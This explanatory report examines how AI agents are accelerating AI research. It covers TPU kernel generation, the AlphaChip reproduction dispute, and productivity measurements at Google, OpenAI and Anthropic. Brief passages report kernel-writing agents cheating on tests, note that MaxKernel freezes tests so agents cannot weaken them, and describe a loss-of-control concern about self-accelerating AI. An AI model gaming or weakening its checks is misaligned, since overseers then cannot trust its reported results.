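Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system for generating and validating kernels, meant to make models cheaper to serve. NVIDIA has published the software for its Kernel Design Agents, which it tried on the contest Baidu's team entered.

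### MaxKernel

Google's MaxKernel (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes TPU kernels in Pallas, the language of the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve tuned. Several agents plan, write, test and profile each kernel and tune its tile sizes. The system writes the tests before the search begins and then freezes them so the agents can't make them easier. An engineer can approve each step or let the system run by itself.

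The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's sixth-generation TPU, which is available to rent. They ran five independent searches on each of the 50 JAXBench tasks and kept the fastest correct kernel for each task. The average speedup over XLA's code was 1.62. Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, gives 1.58 and refers to a version of the paper updated on 2 November. In both figures, a kernel slower than XLA's code counts as a speedup of 1, on the reasonable assumption that an engineer would keep XLA's code. Only 34 of the 50 kernels were faster than XLA's code.

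The other headline figure is a speedup of 2.32 over the reference code on eight "production" kernels. Voss presents this as a speedup over kernels written by people, but the experts' kernels were 2.02 times as fast as the reference code, so MaxKernel's were about 15% faster than theirs. The paper's detailed results give different averages, 2.69 for MaxKernel and 2.43 for the experts, which reduces the lead to 11%.

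Even that lead comes from one kernel. These are the detailed results, as speedups over XLA's code:

| Operation | Human experts | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
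| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |

Without paged attention, the averages would be 2.36 for MaxKernel and 2.43 for the experts. MaxKernel is roughly as good as the experts overall, but much better or much worse on particular operations. A team that can run both would use the faster kernel for each operation.

The baseline matters just as much in the paper's tests on newer models. MaxKernel made a training step for part of the Qwen3-Next model run 4.7 times as fast as ordinary JAX code. It cut the running time of a kernel that an expert had already written in Pallas by 8.7%.

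The eight production kernels are public. According to Tschand and colleagues, the operations come from MaxText and the experts' versions from Tokamax, another public Google library. "Production" here means that the operations and their sizes come from real language models, not from Google's private workloads. Google has also open-sourced MaxKernel and JAXBench, so an outsider who rents a TPU and pays for Gemini can repeat the whole experiment, which is impossible with AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel.

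#### When documentation helps

JAXBench also compares the kernels a model writes with and without reference material on the hardware, a kind of test that neither group at Meta published for MTIA. Pallas is much rarer in public code than the usual GPU languages, and language models often invent Pallas commands that don't exist. When Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a summary of the TPU hardware, a guide to Pallas, code examples and rules for avoiding errors, the share of correct kernels rose from 5.8% to 37.3%. All of this material came from public documentation.

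Amazon's team got the opposite result on the B200. When they required agents to read reference documents that had previously been optional, the best kernels on 233 problems were about 2% slower, a difference that could easily be chance. Those agents also lost some machine time to a fault, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

The two results probably differ because there is far more public code for the B200 and Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash. In Amazon's final run, 98.4% of the kernels the agents submitted for testing were correct, which left little for documents to fix. If that explanation is right, private documentation gives a company the largest advantage on chips that few outsiders program, and the advantage may shrink as models improve.

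## AlphaChip and the dispute over reproducing Google's chip layouts

AlphaChip, which arranges the components of a computer chip, is older than the systems described so far and does not use a language model. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs since 2020. Since 2021, researchers have argued over whether AlphaChip beats older methods. The argument has been hard to settle because Google trained and tested it mostly on confidential chip designs.

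### Placing the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the cells and wires fit well around them. (AlphaEvolve's TPU change altered the circuit itself, which is an earlier step.)

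Bad placements lead to long wires, which slow the chip and increase its power use. But commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, and human designers may repeat the process for months.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in the journal *Nature*, trained a neural network for the task with reinforcement learning:

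1. The network places the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest.
2. A simpler program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and places those, treating the connections between components as springs.
3. An evaluator scores the finished layout, and training adjusts the network to make layouts with good scores more likely.

The design software takes days, which is too slow for a network that needs tens of thousands of examples. The evaluator instead calculates a "proxy cost", a weighted sum of estimates of wirelength, congestion (how crowded the wiring is) and density (how tightly packed the components are). To estimate the length of a connection, it draws the smallest box around the points to be joined and adds the box's width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The proxy cost does not include timing or power.

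The network first trained on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, a step called pre-training, and then on each new block for up to six hours. It was meant to improve with experience, whereas older methods start from scratch on every block.

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five other TPU blocks. Compared with the TPU engineers' layouts, AlphaChip's had wires that were 2 to 6% shorter on three blocks and about 0.3% longer on two. The worst timing violation was smaller on all five blocks, but the total of all timing violations was larger on three.

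The network also beat simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve it and occasionally one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck. Annealing's layouts had 14.4% more estimated wirelength than the network's, even though it ran for 18 hours.

Google did not release the TPU blocks. The only public design in the *Nature* paper was Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros.

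### The San Diego study

Google published code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. A team at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). (This is a different Cheng from the one on the Berkeley team.)

The San Diego team had the reinforcement learning code and could ask Google's engineers questions, but it lacked the TPU blocks, a pre-trained network and Google's annealing program. Google had released two important parts, the one that places the clusters and the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs without readable source code. The team worked out what these programs did and rewrote them. It also made new test cases from three public designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool.

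For annealing, the team followed *Stronger Baselines*, in which a second group of Google researchers had found that a better version of annealing beat the network. Google refused to publish that paper because an internal committee decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. Google also fired an internal critic, who sued and alleged fraud. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), he had told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud.

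In the San Diego tests, a placer sold by the software company Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by annealing and then Google's code. On Ariane, Google's code took 32 hours, annealing 12.5 hours and Cadence's placer three minutes. Google's code did beat RePlAce, an academic placer that Kahng had helped write and the *Nature* paper had also used for comparison.

The team also questioned the evaluator. They ranked layouts of one design by proxy cost and by the design software's final measurements, then compared the rankings. The correlation was about 0.3 for wirelength and 0.05 for power and total timing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Goldie and colleagues object that the team used a single design and left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving those out probably weakened the correlation, but a search chooses among good layouts in its later stages, and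 the proxy seems to be a poor guide to timing among those.

### Markov's critique

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the San Diego results with those of *Stronger Baselines* in a June 2023 preprint, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). He ran no new experiments. His main objections were:

- Google's version of annealing was weak. It could swap two macros or shift one to a neighbouring position, but could not move one macro a long way.
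- Google gave RePlAce clustered circuits, although its designers meant it to work on individual cells.
- The *Nature* paper gave no details about the human designers or how long they worked on each block.
- The six hours per block did not include pre-training.

Markov also argued that Google's use of the layouts in real chips did not prove they were better. He suggested that companies often use their own tools even when these are somewhat inferior, and that Google could have used the network on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, though he presented this as speculation. He concluded that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the research had substantially undermined the paper's integrity.

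Few of the people involved were neutral. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng had supervised Markov's doctorate and had reviewed the original paper for *Nature*. The Google researchers were defending their own work.

### *Nature*'s review and the released model

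In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims, and began an investigation with a second round of peer review. An article that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author. *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

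*Nature* removed the warning in September 2024 and published an addendum by the paper's authors. At the same time, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the name AlphaChip and the release of a pre-trained network.

One dispute was over a step that the *Nature* paper had left out. Before clustering the standard cells, Google's code read in their rough positions from commercial design software. The San Diego team had found that this step improved important measurements by 7 to 10%. Google repeated the test on one TPU block and found no benefit. The San Diego team later found none either, using a newer version of the code and a different test case, so the step probably explains little of AlphaChip's performance.

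In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), a published version of his critique, Markov objected that Google had not disclosed the pre-training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the network had already seen the circuits used to test it. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google for results on public benchmarks and did not get them.

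### Google's reply and the retest

In November 2024 Goldie and colleagues published their reply. They argued that the San Diego team had not run the method described in *Nature*. The team then repeated its experiments with these objections in mind. The results are in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a revision whose text dates from November 2025. The settings were:

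| | Google's 2021 paper | 2023 study | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network |
| Data collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training length | Until progress stopped | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 study skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without ever showing it a game of Go. The San Diego team answers that Google had not released a pre-trained network at the time, and that according to Google's own instructions for Ariane, training from scratch worked as well or better. The retest partly supports Google. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network produced a good layout. But on the ordinary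 Ariane, pre-training saved little time.

**Data collectors** are programs that generate layouts for the network to learn from. The 2023 study used about a twentieth as many as Google. The San Diego team cites a later paper in which Google researchers reported that more collectors speed up training but don't improve the final result. In the retest, the team used ten times as many collectors as before and let the runs take longer.

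Goldie and colleagues reproduce a chart in which layouts improve as the number of GPUs rises, but the chart stops at eight. The San Diego team used eight GPUs, the same number as in Google's instructions for Ariane. On Google's own version of Ariane, the team got a slightly better proxy cost than Google had published, which suggests that the team's setup was sound.

Goldie and colleagues examined the training records for four of the six test cases and found that training had stopped while the network was still improving or after it had become unstable. The San Diego team doubled the training length and restarted runs that failed. Training from scratch still failed every time on some designs. Even with identical settings on the same machine, one run could learn while another did not.

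Wiring problems differ between manufacturing processes, so Goldie and colleagues argue that results at 45 and 12 nm are weak evidence about modern chips. The San Diego team added 7 nm versions of its three designs, using a public academic kit, and converted Google's own 7 nm Ariane. This is probably the team's least complete answer, because the academic kit is not a real manufacturing process and Google's Ariane file lacks the timing data needed to finish the layout.

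#### Results of the retest

The main comparison covered three designs, each in three processes. Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost on all three versions of MemPool, the largest design, and better total timing in slightly more than half of the nine cases.

Annealing was also much cheaper. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, renting the hardware cost roughly $2,100 for AlphaChip (64 hours on machines at about $33 an hour) and roughly $36 for annealing (11 hours on one machine at about $3 an hour).

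Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Goldie and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair because the software is secret, came out years after their method and may have borrowed from it. The San Diego team therefore also tested a 2019 version of the placer on one design. That version predates Google's first paper on the method, and its wires were still about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. But the team used Cadence's software to finish and measure every layout, which may have favoured Cadence's placer.

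Two of the team's choices are further reasons for caution. The team strengthened annealing by running 80 copies at once and regularly replacing the worse layouts with copies of the best ones. It also did not use a newer cell-placement program that Google now recommends with AlphaChip, because it wanted to test the 2021 method. The retest is therefore good evidence against the claim that the original method beat annealing in general, but weaker evidence about AlphaChip as Google uses it today.

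The retest also gives a rough indication of how much Google's private data helped. The San Diego team pre-trained its own networks on flipped, shifted or smaller versions of the test designs. Google's network, pre-trained on 20 different TPU blocks, reached a lower proxy cost in every comparison. The team's attempts to pre-train on larger or more varied sets often failed, so outsiders would need more than a collection of chip designs to repeat Google's pre-training.

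As of November 2025, the San Diego team knew of no one else who had published a successful reproduction. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many examples.

### What more disclosure could settle

Google could resolve several points without revealing a TPU design. It could release the annealing program from the *Nature* paper and the source code of the two compiled parts, which would show how strong its comparison was. It could also run AlphaChip on the San Diego team's public designs, with whatever settings and computing power it chose. If AlphaChip's layouts were better, anyone with the design software could check them without repeating the training.

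Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the circuit files behind its 2023 results at 45 nm and never got them. The team has since published the data and scripts for the retest, but it cannot recreate the clustered circuits from 2023 because the clustering program gives different results each time.

Google's best evidence is harder to check. In May 2020 it compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and it came first more often than the human experts. This conflicts with the San Diego results, but both could be right if AlphaChip suits TPU blocks unusually well or if Google's engineers did not get the best possible results from the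 commercial software. An outsider would need the blocks and the software settings to find out. Google says the vendors' licences also forbid it from publishing such comparisons.

Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, as well as 7 in a general-purpose processor. They add that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, which makes it less likely that Google used them just to support a research paper. But these counts do not show how much faster or more efficient the chips became. To measure that, somebody would have to place the same TPU blocks with a strong version of annealing and a current commercial tool, then compare the finished results with AlphaChip's. Google could do this itself or let an independent expert do it under a confidentiality agreement.

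## Agents working on new models at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

AlphaEvolve, KernelEvolve and AlphaChip improve one program or layout at a time, and an evaluator scores every attempt. Agents that help build new models have broader jobs. They may write training code, start an experiment, watch it for faults and interpret the results, often without a score to show whether the work was good. They could save far more than a faster kernel does, but their contribution is much harder to measure.

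### Google's measurements for Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 13 October 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers AI R&D in its chapter on loss of control. The worry is that AI systems that speed up their own development could improve faster than people can understand and control them.

Google found no significant acceleration of AI R&D as a whole. It did find that some parts of the work are becoming automated, although humans remain involved.

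Google tracks how much code AI writes and, separately, what share of code changes agents make. An engineer who accepts a line from an autocomplete tool adds to the first figure but still decides what to change, whereas an agent that makes a whole change does more of the work. The agents' share of code changes rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. At that rate it would double about every seven and a half months.

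However, a code change can be anything from a corrected typo to a new training method, and agents may get the easier changes. They may also make small fixes that engineers would never have bothered with, which raises the agents' share of changes without saving anybody time.

#### Google RE-Bench

Google also tested agents on Google RE-Bench, a set of 74 internal tasks. It carried out 1,389 runs, about 19 per task, and the agents completed about half.

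That result could mean that the agents always succeed at half the tasks and never at the others, or that they have a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. In the first case, engineers can learn which tasks to hand over. In the second, they have to check every result but can run the agent again if it fails.

The two cases also differ in how precise the result is. Suppose that one model made all the runs and that the 74 tasks are a random sample of Google's research work. If the agents had an even chance on every task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate from 1,389 runs would be about 47% to 53%. If they always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, repeating a task would add no information, and the interval would be about 39% to 61%. Companies probably don't choose test tasks at random, though, because some work is much easier to turn into a test.

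Measuring how much time agents save also requires comparing their completion rate with human performance. *RE-Bench*, a public test from 2025 with a similar name, compared human experts and AI agents on the same tasks in the same environment. The humans gained more from extra time. They narrowly beat the best agents when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the experiment shows how much a comparison can depend on the time limit.

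#### The staff survey and the capability index

Google also surveyed senior staff, who can take into account parts of the job that are hard to test, such as choosing a research direction. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

Google also looked for acceleration using a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare each new model with the trend set by earlier ones. If AI were speeding up research a lot, new models should start to score above that trend.

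Argon scored above the trend, but Google did not credit automation with the gain. That seems reasonable, because an index can't identify the cause of an improvement. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and a model released six months after the last one gains 8 points instead of 5. The extra 3 points equal about three and a half months of ordinary progress, but the score would be the same whether they came from agents, a larger training run, better data or a researcher's new idea. Models' scores also vary around any trend, so a single high score is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

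The other measurements don't point to automation as the cause either. Agents made only about a tenth of code changes in the months before Argon's release, and they failed about half of Google RE-Bench. They may still have helped with a few experiments that mattered a lot. To find out, Google would have to trace the improvements in Argon back to the people or agents who found them, or have some teams work without agents for a while.

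### Kavukcuoglu's statements

About six weeks after Argon's release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said on Google DeepMind's podcast that agents control part of the lab's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model.

Accounts of the podcast differ a little on how much the agents decide. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, describes agents that plan and evaluate experiments. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, says they also choose which experiments to run and manage the budgets, and that people can see their reasoning. Faisal adds that Google has not disclosed how much of its compute the agents control or which experiments they run. The agents could be trying out settings on small models within a fixed allowance or deciding which major design changes to test.

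In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory was still some way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. But in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

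Kavukcuoglu seems to have used the term in two senses. In the second interview, as reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), it covers AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next generation. He did not claim that this process runs by itself, and he said that people would continue to oversee it. On the podcast, he was presumably talking about a process that needs little or no human help.

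### How both accounts could be true

Toner and colleagues note that some observers see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Google's safety report and Kavukcuoglu's second interview also differ mostly in emphasis, and they may well describe the same facts.

Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. Suppose a new model takes 200 days to develop, including 60 days of writing and debugging code. If agents halve those 60 days, the project takes 170 days, or 15% less. The engineers' daily work would be very different, and their manager could fairly call AI a major factor, but the saving might be too small to stand out from the usual variation in development time between models.

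More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Faisal reports that each has a different trade-off between speed and depth. A company can make several versions of a model from much of the same research. Agents could shorten the tuning and testing of each version without speeding up the next large advance.

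Timing may also matter, because three of the four models came out after Argon and may have benefited from more recent agents. But the gap is short, and at the same growth rate, the agents' share of code changes would have reached only about 14% by November. The use of agents to run experiments could have grown much faster, and a count of code changes would miss most of it.

Google's incentives also differed between the two accounts. A company that reports rapid acceleration in a safety report may have to add safeguards or delay a release, while an executive talking to a financial newspaper has good reason to describe rapid progress. These incentives don't make either account false. Google could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing what share of its research compute agents control each month and how often an agent's experiment leads to a change in the next model.

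### OpenAI's use of its own models

OpenAI had made a similar claim in February 2026, when it introduced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. These versions could contribute only to the later stages of the work, since they had to exist before they could help. To judge how much they helped, an outsider would need to know how long the same debugging would have taken without them.

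OpenAI's later figures are more specific. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company reported these results for agents in November:

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours, without human help | 46% |
| Checks on training runs | 79% |
| Complex coding tasks for inference | 25% |

Inference here means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI added that humans are still central to AI development.

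The value of a 46% success rate depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take three hours by hand, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. On average, the agent saves 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes, minus the time spent checking. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher saves about an hour. If it takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time. For a three-hour inference task with a 25% success rate, the agent saves time only if checking takes less than 45 minutes, and errors in complex software can easily take longer than that to find.

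Training runs need watching day and night, so even an imperfect agent could be valuable. If a run on 20,000 chips goes wrong and nobody notices for eight hours, the company wastes $320,000, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. An agent that catches most such faults would soon pay for itself, provided that it doesn't wake engineers too often with false alarms. The 79% figure does not separate missed faults from false alarms.

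Udinmwen also reports that top researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, a university lab's computing budget of $200,000 a year would run out in less than nine days. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs may be lower than what an outsider would pay, but few academic groups could afford to use agents on that scale.

#### Tests made from past work

OpenAI has also built tests from its own past work and reported the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. One test uses code changes that OpenAI employees made. The agent gets the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check whether its version works.

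The other test uses 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, such as an unexpected drop in a model's performance. The model being tested gets the code and the records of what happened, and has to find the cause.

In the first test, somebody has already decided what needs to change, and making that decision is often a large part of an engineer's job. The second test is closer to research because the model has to work out what went wrong. OpenAI's models in 2025 did far better on the code changes than on diagnosing the delays. The second test has only 20 problems, so each is worth 5 percentage points and a small difference between two models means little.

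#### The research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is no agreed test for an intern, so whether OpenAI met the first goal is open to argument. In the November figures, its agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which could reasonably count as intern-level work, but they failed three-quarters of complex inference tasks and would need a lot of supervision.

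The second goal is further off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that recent models' best attempts to invent a training method achieved only 15% of the gain from a method people had developed.

### What a private test can show

Public tests usually give an agent a clean set of files and a self-contained task. Inside a company, the agent may find three versions of the same script and a failed experiment that nobody deleted, and it may have to follow a decision made last month.

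*ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) measures how much this matters, using 75 tasks from the real projects of researchers recruited for the study. Each task begins where the researcher asked an agent for something, with unfinished and outdated files still in place. Agents are graded with a checklist on whether they did what was needed.

The best of seven leading models met every item on the checklist in 66.2% of the tasks. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested result and general good practice, but only 28.4% to 40.0% when it also covered earlier decisions and the state of the files. An agent can therefore give an answer that looks good but hinders the project.

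A company's private test suite can include this kind of context for work that outsiders never see, such as a training run on thousands of chips. It can also measure how well agents use the company's own tools, and the company's managers know what each past problem cost. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that models have already seen the answers. But a company may train models for internal use on its own code, which could contain the answers.

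The same secrecy stops outsiders from checking the scores. They would need the tasks, the grading program and a record of what the agents did. RE-Bench published all of these, along with the human experts' results, so anyone can look for mistakes or run a newer model. Google and OpenAI could not publish their full suites without revealing parts of their internal codebases.

Without that material, an outsider can't tell whether the tasks are typical of the company's research, how strict the grading is or whether some agents cheated. Cheating is a realistic concern, as NVIDIA found with its own kernel-writing agents. An outsider also can't tell from private scores which company is ahead. Google's "about half" and OpenAI's 46% are close, but they come from different tasks, and one set may be much harder than the other.

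A company can show an independent evaluator the evidence, but this helps the public only if the evaluator can publish its findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its outside evaluator found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Companies could also release old tasks that no longer reveal anything valuable, such as changes to code they have since replaced. Outsiders could then run public models on those tasks and compare the results with the company's own scores. In the meantime, an AI safety group could build a small suite from its own past projects, as Huang did with volunteers' work. It would need to save the files as they were before each important step and record what a good result required. The suite could measure how useful an agent is to that group, but not how much agents speed up work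 on Gemini or GPT.

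## Anthropic's research agents and its internal code

Google and OpenAI have reported how often their agents succeed at research tasks. Anthropic has also reported how much more code its staff produce with AI. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

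### What the eightfold increase counts

Merging code means adding it to a shared codebase, normally after a review. Anthropic divides the number of lines merged each quarter by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. This is an average, so a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase. The count also seems to leave out unmerged scripts and experimental code, which probably make up a lot of what researchers write.

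Anthropic describes the baseline as 2024, as 2021 to 2024 and, in one place, as 2021 to 2025. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so including the earlier years makes little difference. Output rose during 2025, but the mention of that year is probably loose wording.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The number of lines merged per person has grown eightfold, so the remaining lines, up to 20% of the total, could be as much as 1.6 times what each person used to merge. People are probably not typing more than before, because the remaining lines include automatically generated code and Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's contributions.

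Anthropic calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. It adds that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another case, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting, which would normally take two or three days. An outsider could use the same model but wouldn't have access to Anthropic's cluster or the faults in it.

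### Faster code and better next steps

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real training speedup, because it depends on how slow the starting code was. Like kernel writing, the test has a quick automatic evaluator.

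Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' recorded sessions with Claude Code, each just before the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025.

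However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher mid-project can't tell which kind of moment it is, so the 64% doesn't show that following the model's advice would usually help. Outsiders could repeat this test, but they would need records of their own research sessions.

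### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The calculation uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function. Let *β* be the share of time that a researcher spent coding before AI. The rest of the time went to other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results. Total output is then

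(code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*).

Kwa assumes that AI has not sped up the other work at all. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, total output therefore rises by *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and half the time spent coding, researcher uplift is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the choice of one half, which Kwa describes as roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift would be 8^(1/3), or exactly 2. At a quarter of their time, it would be about 1.7.

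The result depends much less on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa also used a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where *σ* is 1.

| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
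| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to speed up each hour of coding by far more than eight times. A smaller speedup per hour is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend more time coding. These effects nearly cancel out when code output increases about 7.4 times, so the estimate's stability at 8 is partly luck.

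### Longer code, less useful code and badly spent time

The basic calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as worth the same as one from 2024. AI probably speeds up work on routine code more than work on code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With Kwa's central value of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the old level.

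Another problem is that some code works but contributes little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People would not have written such code by hand. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that is best for research, but some may write more code because they enjoy directing agents.

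The effects of these problems multiply. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains adds nothing, the useful increase is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7, and the uplift is only about 1.6. However, if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic estimate rises to 3.2.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and considers one below 2 unlikely, but notes that others at METR disagree. The eightfold figure seems compatible with an uplift anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling its old and new code, deleting every line the programs don't need, and comparing what is left.

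Even a large uplift may not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two.

### Staff estimates and METR's trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that a fivefold uplift would be enough. If so, an actual fourfold uplift would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace.

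METR ran a 2025 trial in which programmers wrongly believed AI had made them faster, and their error was large enough to be a good reason to distrust such estimates. The programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers estimated that AI had sped them up by about 20%. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.8. The factor could easily be different for Anthropic's staff, though, because they have much stronger models and more practice with them.

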